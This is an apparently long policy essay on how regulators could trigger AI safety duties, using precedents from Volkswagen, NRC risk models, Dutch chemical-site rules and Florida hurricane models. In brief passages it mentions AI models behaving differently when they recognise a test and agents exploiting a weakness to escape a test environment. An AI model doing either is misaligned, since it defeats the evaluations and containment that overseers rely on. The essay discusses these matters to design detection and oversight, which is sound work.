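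Road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating, which repeating the official test would never have done. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulators retested the cars and still found excess emissions. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

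The test was public, precise and easy to repeat, which helped Volkswagen deceive regulators for years because its software could recognize the test. Once outsiders had measured the same cars on the road, regulators could confirm the discrepancy and look for its cause, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. German supervisors would have struggled to build such a case from a default probability estimate that was a quarter too low.

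An AI regulator could copy the road test by using an ordinary customer account to give the released model fresh tasks that resemble everyday use. A large gap between the model's score on these tasks and its official score would justify an investigation. It would not prove cheating, because a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could produce the gap even if nobody at the company planned it.

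## Having the regulator fix the risk model

A regulator that gave developers' models surprise tests would still be checking risk estimates that the developers had produced by their own methods. It could instead write a standardised risk model, whose structure and assumptions it fixes for every firm. Each developer would supply only inputs that someone else can check, such as a score on a prescribed test, and the regulator would calculate a risk figure from them. If the figure reached a limit, the duty would start.

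The main reason for a regulator to fix the risk model is that estimates disagree when everybody keeps a private model, as the ammonia-store teams found. European owners of boiling-water reactors had the same problem. *BWR-club PSA Benchmarking* (Karlsson, Frisk and Hultqvist, 2014) reports that owners of similar plants put the yearly frequency of one kind of leak during pump maintenance anywhere from 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.87 × 10⁻⁴, a more than 1,500-fold difference. This was partly because one plant counted only mechanical failures while others counted human error. Karlsson and colleagues called for a common method. Regulators of American reactors, Dutch chemical sites and Florida's home insurers have each imposed some version of one.

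### How NRC grades a safety lapse

Owners of American reactors have their own probabilistic risk assessments, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also keeps an independent risk model of every operating plant. These Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models grew out of simplified event trees from the early 1980s and replaced tables and notebooks that the NRC had to maintain separately for each plant.

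Each model follows its plant's layout, but NRC fixes the assumptions that analysts would otherwise argue about. NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013) prescribes one way of building event trees and one set of figures for how often accidents start, equipment fails and staff make mistakes. The figures are mostly industry averages, and analysts must record any departure from them in the model. Each plant has a single official model at any time. The plan also calls for documentation good enough for an experienced outsider to rebuild most of the results.

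NRC uses these models to decide how seriously to treat a lapse that its inspectors discover. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) describes the steps:

1. An inspector finds a lapse by the owner, such as a poor maintenance procedure, and decides whether it is more than minor.
2. The inspector works through set questions that screen out lapses of very low significance.
3. For the rest, a risk analyst estimates how much the lapse raised the frequency of core damage above the plant's normal level.
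4. A panel chooses a preliminary colour, and the owner can reply in writing or at a public conference.
5. NRC issues the final colour, which the owner can appeal.

| Colour | Increase in the yearly frequency of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million |
| White | Above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 |

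Suppose, with invented figures, that poor maintenance left a pump out of action for 73 days, a fifth of a year. If losing the pump raises the plant's core-damage frequency by 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the increase averaged over the year is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the finding is Yellow. If the owner's model puts the rise at 4 × 10⁻⁵ instead, the average is 0.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the finding is White.

A finding's colour helps to decide how closely NRC watches the plant. In Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), Commissioner Jeff Baran gave the example of the Pilgrim plant, which three White findings had moved into one of NRC's closer categories of oversight in 2015. The extra inspections then uncovered major problems. The model's output only had to justify a closer look at Pilgrim, not prove that the plant was dangerous.

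### What owners and NRC still dispute

When NRC compared its models with the owners' in 2005, about 80% of its figures for a plant's total core-damage frequency were within a factor of two of the owner's. The two sides agree much less about individual lapses. Lochbaum (2015), then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, lists twelve comparisons of their figures for serious findings since 2000 in *Atomic Speedometers*. NRC's figure was higher in all twelve, by a factor of between 2 and nearly 800, and in half of them it was more than 12 times higher. Each colour covers a tenfold range, so a gap of more than 12 times would usually change the colour.

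Lochbaum concluded that neither set of models was fit for making decisions. But his sample exaggerates the gap between them because he looked only at Yellow and Red findings, and cases where NRC's estimate was low would have been rated Green or White. Three of the four largest gaps also involved flooding, and NRC was still adding hazards such as flooding, fire and earthquakes to its standard models in 2013. The models seem to agree best about ordinary equipment failures, which have plenty of data.

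Some stakeholders wanted NRC to drop its models and rely on the owners'. Baran objected that the agency's experts need models "that they know inside and out" and can fall back on if an owner's model has a flaw. In 2009, reviewers from outside the programme examined two of the models and judged them suitable for checking an owner's assessment and prompting questions about it, which is a more modest use than replacing it. NRC also calls its grading "risk-informed", meaning the panel weighs other evidence along with the calculated number.

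Keeping the models current takes continual work. Analysts report errors to a central database, and the official model changes only after a quality review. *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024) reports that the NRC maintains 67 models of operating plants and planned to increase the number it updates each year from six to twelve. Updating all of them takes about 11 years at six a year, and between five and six years at twelve.

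### One program for every Dutch chemical site

In the Netherlands, nobody may build houses or schools where a chemical site would give a permanent, unprotected resident more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death. The boundary of this zone can decide whether a town may build a new district, but a benchmark published in 2001 found that consultants using different software could draw it in very different places. The legislature thought it wrong for a legal limit to depend on the analyst's choice of model, so it settled on one program, SAFETI-NL, in 2006 and made it compulsory in 2008.

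The public health institute RIVM maintains the program and its manual, and a working group approved the manual's first version in July 2007, according to RIVM's *Wat is een QRA* (2009). The manual sets which accidents to consider and how often to assume they happen. For a storage tank, for example, it considers only three kinds of failure: the tank releases everything at once, empties in ten minutes, or leaks through a 10-millimetre hole. The site supplies facts such as what it stores and how much. It then gives the program's input files to the local authority, which can rerun the calculation on its own copy.

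RIVM's staff reviewed the first five years in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013). They found that calculations had become much more uniform and that authorities and companies argued less. The figures in a site's written report sometimes differed from those in its input files, and inspectors could catch this simple error.

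A small change in one accident frequency could still move the line a long way, because the model had so few accident scenarios that the calculated risk could stay almost level over hundreds of metres. Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* on a filling station that sells liquefied gas, where the main danger is that a delivery tanker explodes. Under the prescribed figures, the line was 50 metres from the filling point. Raising the probability of an explosion by 50% moved it to 100 metres, and a tenfold increase moved it to 190 metres.

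The Dutch failure rate for pressurised tanks was quite possibly wrong by a factor of ten. Van Xanten and colleagues, who evaluated the method for a Dutch advisory council on hazardous substances, traced the rate to three studies from 1969 to 1975, mostly of steam vessels. Dutch analysts had cut that rate at least tenfold around the end of the 1970s without a thorough explanation. The British regulator's figure for an explosion at a fixed tank was 40 to 140 times the Dutch one. Other parts of the Dutch method were pessimistic, including its assumption about how much heat kills people, so the errors didn't all favor industry. But every Dutch site used the same failure rate, so comparing two sites' calculations could never have exposed an error in it. The manual also kept an ignition formula that van Xanten and colleagues call physically incorrect, because with a new formula the results would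 no longer have matched earlier calculations.

Companies complained that the fixed failure rates gave them little credit for preventing accidents. A site that inspected its tanks twice as often would usually get the same figure as before.

Revising SAFETI-NL was also slow, because it required a change in the law and a survey of the effects on land use, and those effects could be expensive. By 2013, the program lagged behind the international version of the software. RIVM's *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology* sets out the steps for deciding on a change, so that authorities and companies know what to expect. A new version came into use in January 2025, and RIVM says its results differ very little from the old ones.

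### Florida's approved hurricane models

Florida let private firms build hurricane models and regulated the models' quality. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, companies increasingly set their prices with computer models that simulate thousands of possible storms. Models from different firms gave different expected losses for the same houses, and the firms treated how their models worked as a trade secret, so the state had trouble judging whether a price increase was justified.

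In 1995 the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, whose members include specialists in meteorology, engineering, statistics and insurance mathematics. The commission publishes standards that a model must meet. A team of experts visits each modelling firm to examine its work, and the commission can discuss trade secrets in closed meetings. Insurers may use an accepted model to support the prices they ask the state to approve. The commission revises its standards every two years, and firms must resubmit their models. The state also paid for a public model, built at Florida International University, which regulators can compare with the private ones.

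This arrangement handles secrecy better than the Dutch one and lets firms compete to improve their models. However, the accepted models still give different results for the same houses, and an insurer has some freedom to choose among them. For an AI trigger, that freedom would bring back the problem of a developer choosing reassuring experts, though only within the limits the standards set.

### An invented version for AI

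Suppose a regulator applied the stricter, Dutch kind of design to the invented developer's hacking risk. It would fix the number of hostile groups at 20, the share that use the model at 30% and the damage from a successful attack at $5 billion. It would also publish a table that converts a score on a prescribed hacking test into an added chance of success:

| Score | Added chance that an attack succeeds |
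|---|---|
| 40% to just under 60% | 1 percentage point |
| 60% to just under 80% | 3 percentage points |

The developer supplies only the score. Its 54% gives 20 × 30% × 1% × $5 billion, or $300 million a year. The second team's 64% gives 20 × 30% × 3% × $5 billion, or $900 million a year. If the limit is $600 million, only the second team's score triggers the duty.

The two results still differ threefold, but only because the teams' scores on a hacking test differ by ten points, and they can investigate that by running each other's tasks and reading the transcripts. When the rival laboratory built its own risk model, it reached the same total as the developer but disagreed about every link, and nobody could have settled all four disputes. The regulation would have to prescribe the tasks, harness and number of attempts, or the old disputes would reappear as disputes over how to measure the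 score. It would also have to require far more than 50 tasks, because with 50, chance alone could put the same model in either band.

The calculation doesn't show whether the table is right. Suppose an AI model that scores 54% really adds 3 points to an attacker's chance of success. Every developer with a model in the lower band would then report $300 million when the correct figure was $900 million, and all of them would pass. If each had used its own risk model, their estimates would probably have differed, which would have given an auditor a reason to ask questions. The Dutch failure rate for tanks shows that such an error can last for decades.

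The table is also the hardest part to write, because experts disagree about what a hacking score implies about real attacks, as they did in the malware pilot. A regulator could borrow the structure of SaferAI's larger study, but it would need better evidence for the values.

With everything else fixed, the $600 million limit works as a capability threshold, because the duty starts at a score of 60%. The calculation becomes useful when the regulator changes one of its own figures. If police evidence showed that there were 40 hostile groups, the developer's 54% would give $600 million and start the duty, even though the model was the same. A limit on the score alone would not take the new evidence into account.

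The regulator could also avoid the Dutch mistake of giving little credit for prevention. For example, it might halve the 30% share for any developer whose account checks withstood a prescribed break-in test by outsiders. A model scoring 64% would then come to $450 million, which is under the limit. This would give developers a reason to improve safeguards that outsiders can test.

### False precision and jumps at the edges

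A standard calculation can make a figure look more certain than it is. Uijt de Haag and colleagues warn that users may take the Dutch results as accurate because everyone gets the same ones. The regulator's best defence is to publish, alongside the model, how the result changes under other reasonable assumptions. In the invented case:

| Assumptions | Score of 54% | Score of 64% |
|---|---|---|
| As prescribed | $300 million | $900 million |
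| 10 hostile groups | $150 million | $450 million |
| 40 hostile groups | $600 million | $1.8 billion |
| Every group uses the model | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Uplift rises steadily from 1 point at a score of 50% to 3 points at 70% | $420 million | $720 million |

The model scoring 54% reaches the $600 million limit in two of the five rows, and the one scoring 64% does so in four. The second result is therefore more robust, though neither is certain. The law would still use only the top row, so the developer couldn't choose the row that suited it.

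The last row removes the jump in the estimate at 60%. Under the original table, solving one more task can triple a model's estimated risk. But the duty would still start at exactly 60%, because a smooth curve has to cross the limit somewhere. Phasing in duties would do more to make the change less abrupt. The NRC's colours work this way, since a plant that moves from Green to White gets more attention but doesn't have to close. An AI regulator could ask for an independent rerun of the test at a lower figure and require expensive security measures only at a higher one.

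### Assumptions that go out of date

Pipes and tanks change slowly, but a hacking test can become useless within months, and each new model may help criminals in ways the table doesn't cover. The regulator could schedule revisions, perhaps twice a year, and revise early after a serious incident or a new uplift trial. Giving each version a fixed expiry date would be safer than promising to review it. The Dutch calculation method for stores of packaged chemicals dates from 2009, and RIVM has had to examine whether it is still current.

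Frequent revision also has a drawback, because each new table could push released models over the limit. Their developers would lobby against it, as landowners have reason to do when a revision moves the Dutch line. The legislature could reduce the delay by putting the method in the statute and leaving the numbers to a technical body. It could also apply each new table to new models immediately but give developers of released models a few months to comply.

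Some changes are too large to handle by updating a number in the risk model. Uijt de Haag and colleagues recommend asking questions before applying the standard method to a new technology, such as whether the substance, the process or the way of running it is new. An AI regulator could ask whether attackers use the AI model in a way that the chain doesn't describe. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face involved no hostile group, so its contribution under the formula would be zero.

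### Secret evidence and the right to contest

The figure of 20 hostile groups might rest on intelligence reports. The regulator could publish the number and show the evidence only to a few reviewers with security clearance. NRC already keeps its grading rules for cyber security and for mock attacks on plants secret. It also removes confidential company information from the failure data behind its standard models before publishing industry averages. Outsiders can use the averages but can't check how NRC calculated them from the original reports. An average based on a handful of informants would reveal too much or mean too little, so developers and the public would have to trust the reviewers.

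Developers should be able to challenge the parts of the risk model that aren't secret. Dutch law allows a company to use another model if the difference matters to the decision, tests show the other model is better for that case, its results are well documented and reproducible, and other companies can use it too. The last condition is particularly useful for AI, because a developer that produced an uplift trial supporting a lower figure would have to let its rivals rely on the same figure. But the Dutch received only two requests in five years. They rejected one immediately for lack of information and found the other, a new model of burning gas jets, acceptable on condition that others could use it. Uijt de Haag and colleagues themselves call the procedure cumbersome.

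The NRC aims to finish grading a lapse within 255 days of identifying it, and some AI developers would have released another model by then. A regulator could apply the standard figure while it considers a developer's challenge, so that the developer gains nothing by prolonging the dispute.

Outsiders who think the figure is too low also need a way to challenge it, since developers have no reason to. The regulator could require each developer to file its own estimate next to the standard one and explain any large difference. Bank supervisors use standardised figures in a similar way to limit what banks gain from using their own models. If several developers' estimates exceeded the standard figure, the table would probably be too lenient. Developers would be reluctant to report that, so the regulator would do better to collect estimates from independent teams too.

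### Too few experts

Applying a standardised model takes fewer experts than writing one. This suits a regulator with few evaluators, such as the EU's AI Office, but puts a heavy burden on the people who write and maintain the model. Even established agencies can lose the necessary skills. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, an NRC commissioner describes the people leaving the agency as "the very senior, most experienced folks".

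Making the program easy to use can also lower the quality of the work. By 2010, about 190 Dutch organisations had a licence for SAFETI-NL after sending one person on a four-day course. The country needed only about 250 calculations a year, so most users had little practice, and the quality of their work varied widely. The authorities responded in 2013 by gathering their own specialists into a few expert groups to approve the calculations. An AI regulator could start with a small team that runs the calculation itself.

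Even experienced teams read the same instructions differently. In a benchmark described by Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, six organisations used their own programs to calculate the effects of the same invented radioactive release. Differences in how they interpreted the task significantly affected the results, and it took three rounds of clarification to reduce the variation. Trying out the draft rules on several auditors, as in Diver's experiment, could reveal such ambiguities before the rules take effect. NRC guidance calls for a similar trial, preferably with real cases, before the agency adopts a new way of grading lapses. Such a trial would show whether teams can apply the rules consistently, but the regulator would still need separate evidence, such as uplift studies with realistic attacks, that the numbers in the table are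 right.

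## Writing a trigger that uses both quantities

Suppose a regulator has a score from a hacking test that outsiders can rerun, and a risk estimate that outsiders mostly can't check. The simplest policy is to base the start of safeguards on the score alone, because it is easier to verify. People who write and study triggers disagree about whether that is a good enough reason.

### A duty that binds only the honest

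Suppose two companies promise stronger security once their estimated yearly risk of a catastrophe reaches 1 in 10,000. One makes an honest estimate, reaches the limit and pays for the security. The other chooses more favourable assumptions, reports 1 in 20,000 and pays nothing. If nobody can prove the second company wrong, the first is worse off for being honest. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company with a weaker or less verifiable trigger also puts pressure on its rivals to match it.

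They give an example from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI treated the model as High for hacking and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold, so the result triggered no requirements under that policy.

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum trigger that would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole attack. Testers would use a fixed harness, a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts chosen in advance. No model had completed the attack before 2026, and they argue that a line between never and sometimes completing it is harder to dispute than a line at a success rate of, say, 5%.

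The paper's rule is triggered when a lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero. The bound is meant to keep a single lucky success from triggering the rule, but the one the paper uses is above zero whenever at least one attempt succeeds. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would trigger the rule in about 40% of tests with 10 attempts and 92% of tests with 50. The regulator would have to set the number of attempts, or companies would choose a small one.

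The token budget creates a similar gap. Success rates kept rising with larger budgets, so a model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed with more. Attackers don't have to stop at the testers' limit. The trigger is only partly useful for comparing the strongest models, because two of them had already passed it by April, so Anterola and colleagues place further triggers above it for models that find software flaws or break into hardened systems unaided. They call their lowest trigger verifiable but not yet enforceable, since no authority can compel the necessary audits and punish a company for missing a shared limit.

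### Risks without a good test

A regulator that uses only what it can verify will concentrate on risks that happen to have good tests. Anterola and colleagues tried to write a matching trigger for biological weapons and concluded that they couldn't yet. They found no test that met all three of their conditions: models had not already mastered it, several organisations had validated it, and it covered every stage of an attack.

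Models have almost mastered the questions about planning. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, GPT-5.5 scored about 52%, against about 22% for experts. Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people come closest to covering the whole path. Claude Opus 4 multiplied the scores of people's written protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the figures had no error ranges, so the differences may be due to chance.

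If the regulator insisted on a test that anyone could rerun, it would probably choose the troubleshooting questions. The trigger would then apply to nearly every new leading model, and the regulator would learn little from it about the physical stages where attackers are still likely to get stuck. The regulator could also leave biology without a trigger, but that would be worse.

Risk estimates avoid this problem because they can cover any danger that someone can describe. Koessler and her co-authors add that risk estimates can express different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, so a regulator can demand the same level of safety from each. Separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology might tolerate much more risk in one than in the other without anyone noticing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly gave low marks to companies without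 a measurable risk tolerance. But risk estimates are no easier to check where the tests have gaps, and experts' estimates are especially far apart in biology.

### Using the estimate to place the score

Koessler and her co-authors recommend using risk estimates to set capability thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues tried this for hacking. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year in damage. They start from an outside estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime losses but supply many of the other inputs themselves, and they call the result illustrative.

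They place the trigger at the first completed attack without using that figure, and say that it would stay there even if the dollar figures changed. This is sensible given the uncertainty, but it means that they didn't use the risk model for the purpose Koessler and her co-authors had in mind.

The estimate is more helpful for deciding how strong the safeguards should be. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce harmful use to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The 90% range for cybercrime losses runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which by itself moves that target between about 7% and 0.7%. The $1 billion is also a rough limit, because it comes from state laws about single incidents, while most of the estimated damage comes from many small crimes. Even at the low end of the range, though, public access would add more than $13 billion in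 damage a year. A rough estimate can therefore show that a release is far over a damage limit, but not exactly where to set a score limit.

### Checking the safeguards

Regulators could also inspect what companies do to prevent harm, whatever the model's score or estimated risk. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues rated verifiability highest but cared much less whether thresholds were numerical (0.62), so a checkable duty doesn't have to depend on a number.

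OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two safety reviews that the company requires, one before a model moves from research to use by its staff and one before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to escape from its test environments. California's recommendations of November 2026 would put outsiders in charge of more of this work. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The testers would give regulators unredacted findings, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports, whereas Illinois lets developers redact them.

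Safeguards are often easier to test than dangerous capabilities. An auditor can try to fool the account checks or break out of the test environment and record what happens. If the duty applies to every model from a large developer, nobody gains by distorting a score. But if an auditor in June had only confirmed that OpenAI had an isolated test environment, they would have missed the weakness that its agents exploited in July.

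This approach doesn't remove the need to measure the model, either. OpenAI itself judges whether its protections are sufficient "for the model's capabilities and access". A regulator that demanded the strongest safeguards for every model would burden the developers of many harmless ones. Australia has announced a law that would require security controls and independent evaluation, but the government hasn't said which companies or models it would cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists acceptable risk, access to models, independent verification and safety evidence before release as separate gaps in regulation.

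### An invented comparison of 100 models

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the two quantities might work together. Suppose developers release 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. A miss is a dangerous model that escapes the duty, and a false alarm is a harmless one that has to meet it. Suppose also that one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. A "shaded" risk estimate is one that the developer has lowered to stay under the limit.

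| What starts the duty | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 9 | 49 |
| Honest risk estimate | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Shaded risk estimate | 7 | 0 | 140 |
| Either one, with honest estimates | At most 1 | At most 13 | At most 33 |
| Either one, with shaded estimates | At most 2 | 9 | At most 49 |
| Only both together, with honest estimates | 2 to 3 | 0 to 4 | 40 to 64 |
| Only both together, with shaded estimates | 7 to 9 | 0 | 140 to 180 |

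A risk estimate is the best single trigger if it is honest, with an expected loss of 24, compared with 49 for the score. If there is a chance *q* that the estimates are shaded, the expected loss is 24 + 116*q*, which is below 49 only if *q* is less than about 22%. The German banks' record on default probabilities suggests that a regulator should not assume *q* is that low when the estimate decides how much a firm has to pay.

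If either the capability score or the risk estimate can trigger the safety duty, the regulator gets most of the benefit of honest estimates, and understated estimates leave it no worse off than using the score alone. The costs given are upper limits because the total is lower if some models meet both triggers.

The last two rows describe a law that lets a low estimate of risk cancel a duty triggered by a high score. With shaded estimates, this leads to roughly three times the loss of using the score alone. The loss may be higher even with honest estimates, because a dangerous model avoids the duty if either its score or its risk estimate is too low.

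### What the comparison assumes

How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm is a value judgment, and Koessler and her co-authors list the balance between the two among the difficult choices behind any risk threshold. If a miss were only as bad as 5 false alarms, the risk estimate would be the better single trigger up to a 38% chance of shading, but if it were as bad as 100, that limit would fall to about 18%. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (-1.43), mildly opposed letting governments do so (-0.42), and favored panels that include both (1.08).

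The comparison also assumes that the score reflects what the models can do. If the developers had tested their models with poor tools, the score might miss 6 dangerous models and raise only 3 false alarms, for a total loss of 123. The score's advantage therefore depends on outsiders rerunning the tests.

Developers may also change their estimates in response to the rule. If a company's risk estimate can only add to its duties, the company has no reason to make it carefully. Most companies would probably report low figures, leaving the regulator with only the score to rely on. To gain anything more, the regulator needs estimates from independent evaluators, its own standardised model or another source outside the company. But outsiders can exaggerate. If a rival's estimates flagged all 100 models, there would be no misses but 90 false alarms, for a cost of 90. An outsider's risk estimate should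 therefore trigger something cheap, such as a second test, before anything expensive.

### Who has to prove what

When a score is near the limit, statistical uncertainty can decide the outcome, so the trigger has to specify who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the developer must show that the whole 95% interval for its score is below 60%. The invented developer, with 54% on 50 tasks, would fail because its interval extends to about 67%. With 54% on 380 independent tasks, it would pass, because the interval would be about 49% to 59%. This rule gives the developer a reason to run a larger test. If the regulator instead had to show that the whole interval was above 60%, the developer would benefit from testing as little as possible.

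Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would require registered outside evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable risk of soon causing a disaster that killed or badly hurt more than 50 people or did over $1 billion in damage, and the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge. California's proposal would let officials halt a model immediately, while a court reviews the order, if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model.

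Of the two proposals, neither of which is law, Anthropic's draft better protects companies against mistaken orders, but the model could stay in use while the government argues over an estimate that depends partly on the company's own records. California's version seems better suited to a danger that could develop within hours, if the court acts quickly. UA.News reports that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed.

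### A drafting checklist

1. *Start scrutiny when either quantity looks worrying.* Scrutiny means an independent rerun of the tests and a check of the safeguards. A mistaken risk estimate then costs some testing time instead of a halted release. The level shouldn't be so low that every minor model qualifies, because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* warns, a badly placed threshold can encourage auditors to churn out poor work.

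2. *Start safeguards with a score on a prescribed test.* The trigger should fix the harness, budget, number of attempts and treatment of refusals, so that outsiders can repeat the test and a developer that shades its score risks exposure. Where no adequate test exists, as in biology, safeguards should start when the developer can't rule the capability out. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this voluntarily.

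3. *Release a developer from safeguards only on evidence that outsiders can repeat.* A neutral laboratory might find that some of the tasks were faulty, or confirm with fresh tasks that the developer has removed the dangerous skill. A lower risk estimate from the developer is not enough, because shading it would then cancel the score.

4. *Make the developer prove that its model is below the limit, and make the regulator justify anything beyond the published duties.* The developer has the model and the records, so it can produce the evidence more cheaply. The regulator's burden gives companies fair notice of what they will have to do. In an emergency, the order should take effect first and the regulator should defend it in court afterwards.

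5. *Publish the limit, the test settings, the score with its interval, the assumptions behind any risk estimate, and the reasons for every release from a duty.* Cleared reviewers can see the dangerous tasks and intelligence reports. Respondents to the survey agreed that companies should announce breaches (0.81), but those from the private sector were much less keen on notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). The law should therefore require the notice.

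6. *Fix the number of re-tests in advance and count all of them.* A model whose true success rate is 62% has about a one-in-three chance of scoring below 60% on a fresh set of 50 tasks. With three tries, the chance of at least one such score is about 70%. If the two sides still disagree, a neutral laboratory should run both sets of tasks, and the safeguards should stay in place meanwhile.

7. *Give each version of the trigger an expiry date, and revise it sooner after a serious incident, a new uplift trial or the discovery of faulty tasks.* A limit that every leading model passes no longer helps the regulator choose between them. The version in force when testing began should apply to each model, so that neither side can move the limit after seeing the score. An emergency order should override this, since new evidence may show that a model already in use is dangerous.
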